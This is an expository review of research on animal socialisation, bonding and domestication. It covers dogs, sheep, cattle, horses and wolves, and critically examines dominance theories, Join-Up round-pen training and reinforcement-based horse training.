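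The finding that puppies kept entirely from people become very hard to tame agrees with much other work from the same years. The evidence that 9 weeks is the best age is much weaker because, as McEvoy and colleagues point out, it comes from three puppies. The puppies socialised at 9 weeks had also seen people only a month before the test, while those socialised at 2 weeks had gone about eleven weeks without them, so forgetting may explain some of the difference. The early isolation studies also can't separate the benefit of meeting people from the harm of growing up deprived.

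Researchers now consider it unethical to repeat such experiments, so the newer evidence is mostly indirect. Of the 29 studies that met McEvoy and colleagues' standards, 14 relied on questionnaires. How much contact a puppy needs is still unclear. Fuller reported in 1967 that two 20-minute sessions a week were enough, and Wolfe described a programme in 1990 that gave laboratory beagles less than five minutes a week. Both considered contact sufficient if the dog reacted well to an experimenter in a laboratory, which is very different from coping with a busy street. The timing also varies by breed. Cavalier King Charles spaniels enter the period later than German shepherds or Yorkshire terriers.

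Espinosa, Zapata and colleagues (2025) looked beyond the first 12 weeks in *Influence of early life adversity and breed on aggression and fear*, using owners' reports on 4,497 dogs. Dogs that had suffered events such as injury, abuse or rehoming in their first six months scored higher for fear (2.21 against 2.06) and aggression (1.93 against 1.82) than dogs without such a history. Dogs whose first bad experience came later scored lower than those that had it early, which supports the idea of a sensitive age. But the differences are small, and the reported effect sizes imply that early adversity accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in either score. In some cases, the dog's temperament may also have led to the adversity, since people are more likely to give up a puppy that is already nervous or snappish.

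### Raising a dog with sheep

A shepherd can use the socialisation period to bond a dog to sheep instead of people. Charles Darwin saw how ranchers did this in Uruguay in 1833. They took a puppy from its mother when it was very young and held a ewe for it to suckle three or four times a day. It slept on a bed of wool in the sheep pen. They kept it away from other dogs and from the children of the family, and usually castrated it. The grown dog had no wish to leave the flock and would defend it as another dog defends its master. When such a dog came to the house for meat, even the smallest house dog could chase it off. Once back among its sheep, it turned and barked, and the house dogs fled.

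Raymond and Lorna Coppinger, American biologists who placed guarding dogs on farms from the late 1970s, used much the same principle without the suckling. A puppy that lives among sheep during its early months treats them as its companions and goes where they go, so a coyote that approaches the flock meets a large barking dog. The dog can protect the sheep without herding them and without the farmer present.

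The method can fail. A puppy that gets too much attention from the family may prefer the house to the pasture, and an adolescent dog may play with lambs roughly enough to kill them. Breeding matters as well as upbringing. Farmers use breeds such as the Maremma and the Great Pyrenees because generations of breeding have left them with little tendency to stalk and chase. A collie puppy raised in the same pen would probably still herd the sheep.

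### How a lamb comes to follow a person

Goslings follow Lorenz or a box without being fed, but a lamb's attachment depends much more on feeding. Nowak, Lévy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Neonatal Suckling, Oxytocin, and Early Infant Attachment to the Mother* with 54 newborn lambs and their 30 mothers. Some lambs could suckle from birth. For the others, the researchers covered the ewe's udder with a thin cloth for the first two, four or six hours, which prevented suckling but still let the lamb feel her warmth and smell her. At 12 hours old, each lamb chose between its mother and another ewe that had just given birth.

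The lambs that had suckled from the start clearly preferred their mothers. Those that had to wait to suckle showed no preference, even when the delay was only two hours. By 72 hours, however, the lambs in every group preferred their mothers. In a further experiment, lambs received a drug in their first four hours that blocks the hormone oxytocin. They explored their mothers less and had no clear preference for them at 24 hours, but the effect had gone by 48 hours. Suckling also raised oxytocin in lambs' blood, while contact with the mother without suckling did not.

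This explains fairly well why bottle-feeding attaches an orphan lamb to a person. Someone who feeds the lamb several times a day provides the experience that normally ties it to a ewe. Nowak and colleagues cite earlier work in which artificially fed lambs behaved affectionately towards their human caregiver, and contact with that person activated the oxytocin system in the lambs' brains.

Foster care can have later effects in mammals too. Orihuela, Mota-Rojas and colleagues (2021), in *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals*, cite an experiment in which rams raised by goats preferred female goats as adults, and goats raised by sheep preferred ewes. They call early learning in farm mammals "imprinting" as well, but a lamb has much more time to bond than a partridge chick. It can wait six hours for its first milk and still bond within three days.

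### Hand-reared wolves and the strange situation test

Early contact with people can make even an undomesticated animal like the wolf manageable. People who want a wolf they can handle have to take the pup before its eyes are properly open, usually in its second week, and then live with it almost day and night. A dog needs far less contact. The biologist Kathryn Lord offered an explanation in 2013. She found that the senses of wolf and dog pups develop at about the same ages, with smell working at two weeks, hearing at four and sight at six. But wolf pups start to walk and explore at two weeks, when they can only smell, while dog pups start at four. Wolf pups therefore have to get used to the world by smell alone, and new sounds and sights may frighten them when they begin to hear and see. Her sample was small, but her explanation fits what wolf-keepers report.

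Without such rearing, wolves tolerate people far less than dogs do. *The Indispensable Dog* (Wynne, 2021) compares how close people could get before the animals fled. Wolves feeding on rubbish in Scandinavia ran when people were around 200 metres away, free-ranging dogs in Rome at 20 to 50 metres, and dogs around Ethiopian villages at about 5 metres.

An animal can tolerate people without being attached to any one of them. To measure attachment, researchers have borrowed the strange situation test, which the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed for small children. A child enters an unfamiliar room with its mother. She leaves it with a stranger and comes back. Later she leaves it alone, and the stranger returns before she does. A securely attached child explores while its mother is there, is upset when she goes, and calms down quickly when she comes back. Wynne reports that many dogs behave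 in much the same way with their owners. The owner's presence makes the dog bolder, and the dog runs to its owner at the door rather than to the stranger.

The results for wolves conflict. In 2005, József Topál and colleagues in Budapest tested hand-reared wolves and dogs at 16 weeks old. The dogs distinguished clearly between their owner and a stranger, and the wolves did not, which suggested that domestication had given dogs a new capacity. In 2015, Nathaniel Hall, Wynne and colleagues tested wolf pups between 3 and 7 weeks old and found that they sought out and greeted their caregiver more than a stranger, though only after two minutes alone. Both findings could be right if wolves lose the attachment as they grow.

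A third study makes that less likely. Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues in Sweden raised ten wolves and twelve dogs by hand under the same conditions and tested them at 23 weeks, when they were older than the Hungarian wolves had been. The wolves preferred the familiar person to the stranger about as strongly as the dogs did. The wolves also paced when left with the stranger and stopped when the familiar person came back. Each study used so few animals that differences in rearing or testing could easily account for the disagreement. But the Swedish wolves show that a wolf can form such an attachment, so domestication probably made it easier and more common rather than creating it.

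Dogs can form a new attachment to a person after half an hour of company. In 2001 Márta Gácsi and colleagues, also in Budapest, studied adult dogs in rescue centres that had little human contact. A person spent ten minutes with each dog on three days. In the strange situation test that followed, the dogs treated this person much as a pet dog treats its owner, while dogs without these meetings did not.

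This result seems at odds with the idea that bonds form only early in life, unless the socialisation period and attachment serve different functions. The early weeks seem to determine whether a dog will accept people at all, and most shelter dogs presumably met people as puppies. After that, a dog can attach itself to one person and later to another. Gácsi and colleagues suggested that the shelter dogs' lack of company had made them especially ready to bond. Dogs also cooperate with people for reasons other than attachment. Wynne puts more weight on people's complete control over what dogs need, which he calls super-dominance.

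### How a ewe learns which lamb is hers

A mother's attachment to her young gives people another means of control. The fluid that surrounds a lamb in the womb repels a ewe for most of her pregnancy, but around birth it strongly attracts her, which leads her to lick the wet newborn. *The main but not the accessory olfactory system* reports that washing the fluid off a lamb often disrupts mothering, especially in inexperienced ewes.

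While a ewe licks her newborn lamb, she learns its smell. The pressure of the lamb in the birth canal makes her brain release oxytocin, which acts on the part of the brain that handles smell and starts a short period of learning. According to Orihuela and colleagues, a ewe needs two to four hours to learn her lamb's smell, and she then rejects all other lambs. She can smell the lamb only within about 25 centimetres, so at a distance she probably relies on its looks and calls, then sniffs it to make sure once it is close.

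Ewes can be rough when they reject a strange lamb. *Ewe-lamb bond of experienced and inexperienced mothers undernourished during gestation* describes tests about two hours after birth, in which 12 experienced ewes each met their own lamb and a strange one. On average they behaved aggressively 3.4 times towards the strange lamb and almost never towards their own. In a crowded flock this keeps a ewe's milk for her own offspring, but it is a nuisance for a shepherd who needs a foster mother for an orphan or for one of three lambs born to a ewe with two teats.

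Shepherds get a ewe to adopt an orphan lamb mainly by changing how the orphan smells. Oregon State University Extension's *How to get ewes to adopt orphan lambs* describes several ways to do this. In slime grafting, the shepherd rubs the orphan with the birth fluids and membranes of the ewe's own lamb just after she gives birth. In wet grafting, the shepherd dips the orphan in something like salt water to remove its own smell. If the ewe's lamb has died, the shepherd can skin it and fit the pelt over the orphan.

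These tricks work well, though reported success rates vary with the source and with when success is measured. *Fostering in sheep* (1989) compared six methods. The best three used soft paraffin, a weak detergent solution or a sacking coat to transfer smell from the ewe's own lamb, and 80 to 93 per cent of attempts succeeded. Farmers Weekly's *Ewe fostering proves best for lambs* reported a trial in which birth fluids worked every time when researchers used them within half an hour of birth. But the vet Phoebe McCarter (2019), in *Lambing Part 6 Fostering, Docking and Castration*, warns that fewer than 60 per cent of ewes may accept the lamb in the long term. A ewe that lets an orphan suckle in a pen may still abandon it in a field, and a farmer has less time than a researcher to check during lambing.

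When smell alone doesn't work, shepherds use force. Alexander (1985), in *Fostering in sheep. IV. Use of restraint*, held ewes by the neck in pens for up to 12 days so they couldn't drive the extra lamb away. Between 69 and 81 per cent accepted it, depending on the breed. The restraint is physical, but it only gives the ewe time to get used to the lamb. A shepherd can also reopen the learning period by imitating a birth. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* reports that stretching the ewe's cervix by hand can help her accept a strange lamb as late as 27.5 hours after giving birth.

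A shepherd who dresses an orphan in a dead lamb's skin so that the mother will nurse it is clearly manipulating her. The ewe uses smell to decide which lamb to feed, and the skin makes the orphan smell like her own. This may do her little harm if her own lamb is dead, but when the shepherd gives an orphan to a ewe whose lamb is alive, the two lambs have to share her milk.

### Making a cow release milk

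Herders have long used a similar trick on cows. Most of a cow's milk sits in tiny sacs in the udder, and a person can't squeeze it out until the cow's brain releases oxytocin, which makes the cells around the sacs contract and push the milk down. *The Role of Oxytocin in Domestic Animal's Maternal Care* (Mota-Rojas, Marcet-Rius et al., 2023) names suckling as one of the main triggers for this release. With many older breeds, the herder therefore needs the calf to start the milk flowing. He lets it suck briefly, then pulls it away and ties it where its mother can see and lick it while he milks her. Egyptian artists carved such a scene on the sarcophagus of Kawit about 4,000 years ago, with the calf tied to the cow's foreleg.

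If the calf dies, the cow may stop giving milk. Farmers in Scotland used to stuff the dead calf's skin with straw and stand this dummy, called a tulchan, beside her. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard recorded stuffed calves among the Nuer of southern Sudan in the 1930s. The dummy can't suck, so it must work through the cow's sight and smell of her calf, helped by the milker's hands.

Modern dairy cows mostly release their milk without a calf. Breeding has made this easier, and cows also learn to respond to udder washing and the milking parlour routine. Dairy farmers commonly take the calf away soon after birth, but Orihuela and colleagues report that five minutes of contact immediately after calving is enough for a cow to form a strong and specific bond with her calf. Some buffalo cows, however, let other calves suckle, especially if they have more milk than their own calf needs.

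### Imprint training of foals

A foal stands within an hour or two of birth and follows its mother soon afterwards, so it seems a likely animal to imprint on people. Robert Miller, a Californian vet, popularized this idea in a 1991 book. His method begins right after birth. The handler holds the foal down, rubs it all over, puts fingers in its ears, mouth and nostrils, taps its feet and runs electric clippers against it, repeating each step until the foal stops resisting. Miller promised that the foal would form a lasting bond with people and accept vets, farriers and riders more calmly for the rest of its life.

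In a study published in 2003, Jennifer Williams and colleagues in Texas tested whether early training imprints foals on people. They divided 131 foals into groups that had no training, a single session at birth or at 12, 24, 48 or 72 hours, or four sessions in the first two days. People then handled the foals as little as possible until they were six months old. The researchers then presented them with various stimuli and recorded their heart rates and how long they took to accept each one. The trained foals were no calmer or better behaved than the untrained ones, and neither the number of sessions nor their timing made a consistent difference. If there were a brief period for imprinting foals on people, at least one of the trained groups should have shown its effects.

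Longer handling helps for a while. Léa Lansade and colleagues in France handled foals every day for their first two weeks and found them easier to manage soon afterwards, but the advantage had faded by six months. A farmer who keeps handling a foal will very likely have a quieter horse than one who doesn't, but this is ordinary learning and doesn't depend on handling the foal in its first hour.

The first hour may even be a bad time to interfere. Séverine Henry and colleagues, also in France, separated newborn foals from their mothers and handled them for one hour after birth. These foals later clung more to their mothers, played less and got on worse with other young horses than foals left undisturbed. The separation may have done more harm than the handling, and Miller's method leaves the mare nearby. Still, a person handling a newborn foal gets in the way while it is getting to know its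 mother.

Henry's group had more success by handling the mare instead of the foal. They gently brushed mares and fed them by hand for about 15 minutes a day during the first five days after birth, while the foals watched. Up to a year later, these foals let people approach and touch them more readily than foals whose mothers had not been handled this way.

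## Whether horses and dogs treat people as dominant animals

A horse that has let people touch it since it was a foal may still refuse to go where they want. Many trainers believe that horses and dogs obey whoever they accept as their superior, so a handler has to take the top rank and keep it. In Diamond's theory of domestication, people also take the top rank. Whether they really do depends partly on what rank means among the animals themselves.

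### Dominance between two animals

The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe introduced the idea of dominance in 1922 after watching hens, which is where the phrase "pecking order" comes from. *Dominance and Leadership* (Hartmann, Christensen and McGreevy, 2017) uses a later definition by the biologist Carlos Drews, which stresses that the animal that keeps losing usually gives way instead of fighting back. Dominance is a relation between two animals, so a mare can be dominant over one horse and subordinate to another. Calling her "a dominant mare" means little unless it is clear which horses she dominates.

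If most pairs in a group have settled which animal dominates, an observer can often rank the animals, though some groups contain triangles in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. The animals don't have to know the ranking. Horses learn from each encounter which companions they can push away from the hay and which they should avoid. There is no evidence that horses have any concept of a hierarchy beyond these pairwise relations, according to the *position statement on the use/misuse of leadership and dominance concepts* from the International Society for Equitation Science (ISES), which promotes research on riding and training. Once two horses have settled who gives way, the subordinate often moves off, so dominance may involve very little aggression.

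A dominant horse isn't necessarily a leader either. An animal leads when it sets off and others follow, and a trained ewe can do this without any special standing in the flock. Among Przewalski's horses, several animals may start a movement together. Hartmann and colleagues cite two studies in which horses followed high-ranking companions more often, and a third that did not find this, though bold horses in it tried to set off more often. Age may matter too. In unpublished work, Christensen trained one horse in each group of four to ignore an opening umbrella. When all four were two-year-olds, the other three took fright and the trained horse fled with them, but a trained horse more than five years old made its young companions less afraid.

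Horses do sometimes drive one another. When a rival stallion approaches, the stallion of a band circles his mares with his head near the ground and his ears back, and herds them together. ISES describes this as the only situation in which stallions control where mares go.

If people control animals by outranking them, high-ranking animals should treat their subordinates roughly as trainers treat horses and dogs. An animal should also defer to the same person in a field as well as in the training yard. A person who imitates a horse should get much better results with horses than an object that looks and moves nothing like one. And an animal that disobeys should be competing for rank, rather than acting out of fear or repeating something that worked before.

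### Monty Roberts and the round pen

The best-known method that relies on this idea is round-pen training, which the Californian trainer Monty Roberts made famous under the name Join-Up. Roberts used it on Queen Elizabeth II's horses at her request. In *The Man Who Listens to Horses*, he describes watching wild mustangs in Nevada as a boy and seeing a mare drive a badly behaved colt out of the herd, then keep him away until he lowered his head and made chewing movements. Roberts calls the body language he learned from such scenes "Equus".

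In Join-Up, the trainer turns the horse loose in a circular pen it cannot escape. He drives it round the edge with noise and abrupt movements, and sometimes steps into its path to make it turn. After a while the horse may lower its head, lick and chew. The trainer then stops driving it, and the horse slows down, walks up to him and follows him about. Roberts thinks the horse has accepted the trainer as it would accept the senior mare of a herd.

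Warren-Smith and McGreevy (2008), in *Preliminary investigations into the ethological relevance of round-pen (round-yard) training of horses*, tested whether mares do anything like this. They put each of six mares in a round pen with a young horse she didn't know and filmed the pair for eight minutes. The mares chased the young horses for 0.73 per cent of the time, or about three and a half seconds per pair. The mares stood in the middle, as a trainer does, and made all the aggressive approaches. But they did not teach the young horses to stay near them. The pairs spent far more time over ten metres apart than within a metre of each other, and less time close together as the test went on.

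The young horses lowered their heads, licked and chewed most when they were facing away from the mare. This is some evidence against Roberts's view that these behaviors signal submission, because one would expect an animal to direct such a signal at the animal it is submitting to. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a horse retreating from a mare also faces away from her.

Six pairs is a small sample, and a mare that had lived with a colt for a year might discipline him differently. But a trainer who uses Join-Up on a new horse is also a stranger and gets results in the first session, so pairs of strangers seem a fair comparison.

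If Join-Up made horses defer to the trainer, that deference should also carry over from the pen to the field, but in one study it did not. Hartmann and colleagues describe the study, by Konstanze Krueger, in which horses learned over several trials to follow the trainer in the round pen but did not follow in a paddock or at pasture. This is easier to explain if the horses had learned how to avoid being chased in that particular pen than if they had accepted the trainer as their leader.

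### A toy car as the trainer

Cath Henshall, a professional trainer and a student at the University of Sydney, replaced the person in the pen with a remote-controlled car. According to the University of Sydney's *Researchers urge rethink of 'Monty Roberts' horse training method* (2012), the car chased the horse until the horse stopped and turned towards it, then left the horse alone for as long as it kept facing the car. Some horses learned to walk up to the car and touch it. Henshall called their responses "similar, though not identical" to those in ordinary round-pen training. She told The Horse's *Remote-Controlled Cars Used to Study Round Pen Training* that this suggests the method may not depend on a trainer's ability to mimic another horse.

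She argues that the horse dislikes being chased and repeats whatever it was doing when the chasing stopped. A toy car has no ears to lay back or tail to swish, so the horses can't have been responding to it as they would to an angry mare. The experiment therefore shows that a trainer doesn't need horse language. Horse language may still make a difference, because the responses were not identical and a person's movements may have added something.

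*A Review of the Round Pen Technique for Training Horses* points out that chasing teaches the horse to get away from the trainer, even though he then expects it to come to him. The wall of the pen probably explains how this can work. In an open field, a chased horse would leave. In the pen it can only run in circles, and the running ends when it turns inwards. The car rewarded the horse for approaching in the same way, by leaving it in peace.

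Supporters of Join-Up call it humane because the trainer puts no equipment on the horse and the horse can choose whether to approach. Henshall replies that the horse must choose between staying with the trainer and being frightened repeatedly. Such a choice, like the threat of a whip, is closer to coercion than to manipulation. Join-Up also relies on a physical barrier, the wall, more than its supporters usually admit.

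### Horses that compete with people

In a review, Hartmann and colleagues conclude that horses probably do not include people in their social order. Horses show rank in contests over things like food, and training usually involves no such contest. Horses and people also have very different bodies, so horses are unlikely to have an inborn response to a person imitating a horse. In one study the review describes, horses moved away sooner from someone who came straight at them swinging a rope, but whether the person's posture was tense or relaxed seemed to make no difference in itself.

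The review also mentions that a horse whose rider has fallen off usually goes back to the herd. That counts against the idea that the horse sees its rider as a leader. It is much weaker evidence about whether the horse sees the rider as dominant, since a subordinate horse has no particular reason to stay with a dominant one.

Horses and people do seem to compete in one situation, feeding time, when stabled horses sometimes threaten the person who brings their food. Hartmann and colleagues explain this by learning: the person puts the food down and leaves, and the horse comes to act as if its threat had worked. That may well be right, but horses learn their rank with each other in much the same way. If a groom regularly backs away from a horse at feeding time, the horse is dominant over the groom in Drews's sense, at least over food. So learning and dominance aren't really rival explanations.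 The disagreement is over whether a horse has a special readiness to submit to whoever holds the top rank, or simply learns what each companion, horse or human, is likely to do.

*The horse-human dyad* (2009) reviews the known interactions between horses and finds counterparts for some of them between horses and people, but warns that the parallel is especially likely to fail during riding. Horses don't carry each other, and a young horse may well experience its first rider as something like a predator's attack.

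### The defence of Join-Up

Roberts's defenders mostly reply that his method works. EquiMed's *Science Backs Monty Roberts Training Techniques* accuses the Sydney student of setting out to discredit him, and relies on a trial reported in *A Comparison of the Monty Roberts Technique with a Conventional UK Technique* (Fowler, Kennedy and Marlin, 2012). The researchers matched 14 untrained horses for how easily they were frightened and how hard they were to handle, then divided them between Roberts and a conventional British trainer. Each trainer had half an hour a day with each of their horses for 20 days.

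All seven of Roberts's horses accepted a saddle and a rider on the first day. The other seven took two or three days to accept a saddle and four to nine days to accept a rider. When the horses first carried a rider, their heart rates peaked at an average of 76 beats a minute in Roberts's group and 147 in the other. Judges who did not know who had trained the horses gave Roberts's an average of 171 points out of 180 for an obstacle course and the others 133. For a simple dressage test, the averages were 149 and 121 out of 170.

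The results are impressive, but the comparison was uneven. Roberts had more than 50 years of experience and the other trainer had 12. Roberts's horses had practised the whole dressage test several times, while the other horses did it in full for the first time on the day of the test. Three of the obstacle tasks, worth 30 points, required the horse to walk backwards, which conventional trainers don't usually teach in the first year. The conventionally trained horses scored nothing on these tasks, which accounts for more than half of the gap on that course. Average heart rates over the 20 days were about the same in both groups. Companies that sell horse products helped pay for the trial.

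EquiMed quotes the researchers as saying that the method is highly effective for the horse's welfare as well as its performance. In the paper, however, Fowler and colleagues say they are reluctant to draw strong conclusions about welfare because they measured only heart rate. They make a reasonable case that Join-Up is less alarming than its critics suggest. During Join-Up without a saddle, the horses' heart rates peaked at an average of 136 beats per minute, when a horse of that age can reach about 220.

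None of this supports Roberts's account of why the method works. Fowler and colleagues describe the method as negative reinforcement, meaning that the horse learns because the trainer removes the pressure when the horse does what he wants. They also report that Krueger's horses followed unfamiliar trainers in the pen, which suggests that the horses had not learned one particular person's rank.

Diamond's claim mostly fails for horses, at least as an explanation of training. One problem is that a horse mostly submits to another horse by moving away, which it also does when frightened, so a trainer can't tell from this alone whether the horse sees him as a dominant horse or as something dangerous. Young horses also clap their jaws at older ones, with their lips drawn back at the corners, which some researchers consider a sign of submission. Diamond's case would be stronger if horses regularly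 did this to their trainers.

Horses clearly give way to pressure and remember whom they can push around. A handler can use both tendencies without resembling a top-ranking horse. ISES warns that trainers who believe they must be the "alpha" tend to use punishment, and a horse that finds its trainer aggressive will mainly try to avoid him.

### How dogs rank one another

Dogs signal submission more distinctively than horses do, which makes it easier to check whether they submit to people. The popular theory of rank in dogs grew out of studies of captive wolf packs that zoos had assembled from unrelated animals. Trainers concluded that a dog that growls at its owner or jumps up is trying to rise in the pack. Some recommended the "alpha roll", in which the owner forces the dog onto its back.

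Bradshaw, Blackwell and Casey (2009), in *Dominance in domestic dogs*, argued against this theory. They watched a group of 19 neutered male dogs and found relationships between pairs, but no overall hierarchy. They argued that people misuse the word "dominance" when they use it to describe a dog's character or something the dog wants. In their view, it is simpler to explain a dog's behaviour by what it has learned from earlier encounters and how much it values the thing in dispute.

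Other researchers have found a hierarchy by looking at posture. In *Dominance in Domestic Dogs*, van der Borg, Schilder and colleagues (2015) reanalysed observations that students of dog behaviour at Utrecht University had made in 1984. Dogs of several breeds spent their days together in an outdoor enclosure. The researchers analysed 107 hours from the last four weeks and ranked the ten dogs that were there throughout. They compared seven postures and 24 kinds of behaviour to find those that one dog in a pair showed to the other, but almost never the reverse.

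The best sign of rank was a dog lowering its posture when it met another. This happened in 91 per cent of pairs, almost always with the same dog lowering itself, and it ranked the dogs in a nearly perfect linear order (0.94, where 1 is perfect). Growling, staring and showing teeth were poor signs because both dogs in a pair did them to each other, sometimes while crouching. Only the highest-ranking dogs took another dog's muzzle in their jaws, and the others licked the mouths of these dogs and passed under their heads. Neither weight nor age predicted rank. The top dog was a young male beagle who had weighed under 11 kilograms when he joined, and he outranked a Malinois more than twice as heavy.

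This is good evidence that dogs can have a stable order, but it comes from one group, in which the dogs slept in separate kennels. The researchers also had to remove two dogs after a severe fight, which may have made the hierarchy tidier. Even so, the three lowest-ranking dogs, who were sisters, had mostly not settled which of them outranked the others.

Van der Borg and colleagues think Bradshaw's group missed a hierarchy partly because it did not record posture. Wynne argues that the Bradshaw group's data do show an order among at least some of the dogs. He also cites a suggestion that well-fed, neutered males had little to compete for. Neutering alone can't be the reason, because *Dominance relationships in a group of domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris)* describes 24 neutered pets at a daycare centre that had a linear hierarchy. Submission was again a better guide to the hierarchy than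 aggression.

Rank seems to matter among free-ranging dogs. In a pack on the edge of Rome, dominant dogs mated more and were more likely to lead the group's movements. Dominance is therefore more closely linked to leading in these dogs than it appears to be in horses.

### Whether the hierarchy includes the owner

Some of the Utrecht researchers had already answered Bradshaw's group in *Dominance in domestic dogs revisited* (Schilder, Vinke and van der Borg, 2014). They argued that people express status with their bodies much as dogs do, so dogs may well understand these signals, and dominance probably plays a part in how dogs relate to people. They also warned owners that trying to enforce their rank is risky.

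In *Dominance in domestic dogs: A response to Schilder et al.*, Bradshaw, Blackwell and Casey (2015) accepted that dominance is a useful way to summarise contests between animals, but not that dogs want status or know that they have it. Engineers have built robots that form stable hierarchies by following simple rules, so a hierarchy is no evidence that its members are trying to climb it. Pets also compete much less than strays. In an earlier report on 24 neutered dogs at a daycare centre, only 7 per cent of encounters between two dogs had any competitive element.

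Bradshaw and colleagues say that Schilder's group offered no evidence that dogs read human posture as a sign of rank. Schilder and colleagues had written that a dog with an unclear rank relationship to a person is more likely to attack when the person's posture is low. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that if a low posture signals submission, it should give the dog what it supposedly wants and make an attack less likely. They find that fear usually explains such attacks better. Both groups reject the alpha roll, in which a person forces a dog onto its back.

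Bradshaw and colleagues also reinterpret mouth-licking as mainly friendly behaviour that helps a young animal stay in the family, because wolf cubs lick adults' mouths to get them to bring up food, and grown offspring greet their parents in the same way. They suggest that dogs may follow a simple rule of being friendly to every group member older than themselves.

The evidence on this rule is mixed at best. The young beagle in Utrecht received mouth licks although several of the dogs were older. Kubinyi and Wallis (2019), in *Dominance in dogs as rated by owners corresponds to ethologically valid markers*, asked 1,151 Hungarian owners to compare two of their dogs. In 87 per cent of the pairs, the owner thought one dog was the boss. That dog usually got the better food and resting place, won more fights and licked the other's mouth less. Age did not explain these differences better than status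 did. But an owner who already thinks of one dog as the boss may remember its behaviour accordingly.

### Super-dominance

Wynne agrees with Bradshaw's group that the popular trainers are wrong, but he thinks dominance explains a good deal about dogs and people. He starts from the puzzle that dogs cooperate readily with people even though they compete with each other more than wolves do. When researchers gave a carcass to groups of each, low-ranking wolves ate about as much as the others, while high-ranking dogs kept the meat to themselves. In another experiment, two animals had to pull strings at the same moment to get food. Pairs of wolves managed it, but none of the dogs did.

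Wynne thinks a dog applies the same rules of rank to anyone it lives with, whatever their species. He finds it implausible that dogs have separate rules for people and for dogs, because mammals aren't born recognising their own species, and a dog that grows up with sheep forms its social bonds with them. People end up with the higher rank for two reasons.

Human and canine signals of rank overlap. Dogs show higher rank by standing tall or biting another dog's muzzle, and lower rank by keeping low, licking the other dog's mouth or passing under its head. People also stand tall to show status and bow or kneel to show deference, and Wynne counts kissing as a sign of submission too. So a person who towers over a dog, strokes its head from above and lets it lick their face is unintentionally acting like a very high-ranking dog.

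People also control nearly everything a dog needs. A dominant dog can take a bone or a good place to sleep, but an owner decides when a dog eats, when it goes out and whether it ever mates. Wynne compares this to a supernormal stimulus, Niko Tinbergen's term for an artificial object that exaggerates the features an animal responds to and so gets a stronger response than the real thing. An oystercatcher, for example, will try to sit on a giant dummy egg instead of its own. Because no dog could have this much control over another, Wynne calls the owner's position super-dominance.

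This leads to quite different advice from that of the popular trainers, some of whom tell owners to walk through doors ahead of the dog. Wynne thinks someone who trains with treats, strokes the dog's head and accepts its "kisses" expresses more dominance than someone who insists on going first.

Nobody has tested the main parts of this theory. If Wynne is right, a dog should respond differently to tall and short people, and to household members who control the food and those who don't. He says researchers lack even basic observations of how dogs and people live together at home, such as how much time they spend near each other. Human observers noticed the overlap of signals by comparing lists of behaviour, and a hand coming down on a dog's head may not mean the same thing to the dog as another dog's head would.

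The comparison with the giant egg is looser than it sounds, because an oystercatcher can see the egg's size but a dog can't see that its owner can stop it ever having puppies. The dog can see who feeds it and opens the door, and ordinary learning might be enough to make it attentive to that person. Someone who feeds a dog all its life could also count as an exaggerated parent, which would fit Bradshaw's account of mouth-licking just as well. A study that varied people's height and their control of food separately would help to distinguish learning from rank, though probably not rank from parenthood.

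Dogs do treat people in some of the ways they treat high-ranking dogs, so a modest version of Diamond's claim may be true of them. But this gives little support to his explanation of why people could domesticate some species and not others, which depends on the wild ancestor already having the instinct to submit. The experiments suggest that hierarchies are steeper in dogs than in wolves, so some of the dog's deference may have evolved after domestication began. Wild wolves do defer to their pack's breeding pair, but these are usually their parents, so if the first people to keep wolves took over an existing role, it may have been closer to a parent's than a ruler's.

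## Training by reward, pressure and human signals

A horse or dog can learn to obey people without treating them as superiors, because animals tend to repeat whatever brings them something good or ends something bad. Positive reinforcement makes a behaviour more likely by following it with something the animal wants, such as food. Negative reinforcement, which Join-Up relies on, does so by removing something unpleasant, such as pressure. Negative reinforcement differs from punishment, which makes a behaviour less likely, but riding teachers often confuse the terms. In *The use of blended positive and negative reinforcement*, Warren-Smith and McGreevy (2007) cite their own survey of accredited instructors in Australia, in which only 7.8 per cent could correctly explain how negative reinforcement applies to horses. Most thought that releasing pressure was positive reinforcement.

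### Teaching a horse to stop

To teach a young horse to stop, the rider tightens the reins, which pull on the bit in its mouth. The horse may raise its head, open its mouth or lean on the reins, but the rider keeps up the pressure until it slows down, then loosens the reins at once. After enough repetitions, the horse slows as soon as it feels the bit press. Riders teach a horse to go forward in much the same way, by pressing with their legs until it moves, as McGreevy (2007) explains in *The advent of equitation science*.

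A moving horse tugs on the reins with every stride, which makes it hard to measure what the rider is doing. In *Rein Tension Signals Elicit Different Behavioral Responses* (2021), Eisersiö, Byström and colleagues avoided this problem by having 20 horses step backwards from a standstill in a stable aisle. A handler stood beside each horse, picked up the reins, and pulled lightly and then harder until the horse stepped back. She usually let go about half a second after the horse began to move. She did this eight times with a bit and eight times with a halter, which presses on the nose instead of the mouth.

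In 18 per cent of the 320 attempts, the horse began stepping back while the handler was still picking up the reins. The combined pull on the two reins was then about 9 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of milk. The horses had at least a year of training under saddle, so their early response mostly reflects what they had learned before the experiment.

However, horses can improve within a single session. In *What is reinforced?*, Eisersiö, Egenvall and colleagues report that the rein tension needed to make a horse step back fell by about half over eight repetitions when the handler released the reins within a second of the horse lifting its first front hoof. In *Effects of pre-conditioning on behavior and physiology of horses*, horses that repeated a short task under rein pressure did it faster each time, with less pressure and less head tossing.

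Beginners may need much longer to learn. *Exploratory behaviour towards novel objects is associated with enhanced learning* describes training 43 one-year-old horses to step sideways in response to increasing pressure on their hindquarters. Over ten repetitions, 22 horses needed less and less pressure and 21 did not. That is about the split one would expect if no horse had learned anything, although ten repetitions is very little training.

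### Why the moment of release matters

A horse does several things in the few seconds that the reins are tight, and it is likely to repeat whichever one it was doing when the pressure stopped. A rider who loosens the reins as the horse throws up its head is teaching it to do that again. Some horses in the stable aisle pushed their heads forwards or downwards against the reins, which raised the tension by about 20 newtons. Eisersiö and colleagues suspect that these horses had learned to do this earlier, because a horse that pushes forcefully can pull the reins out of a rider's hands, which would mean that their riders had trained them accidentally.

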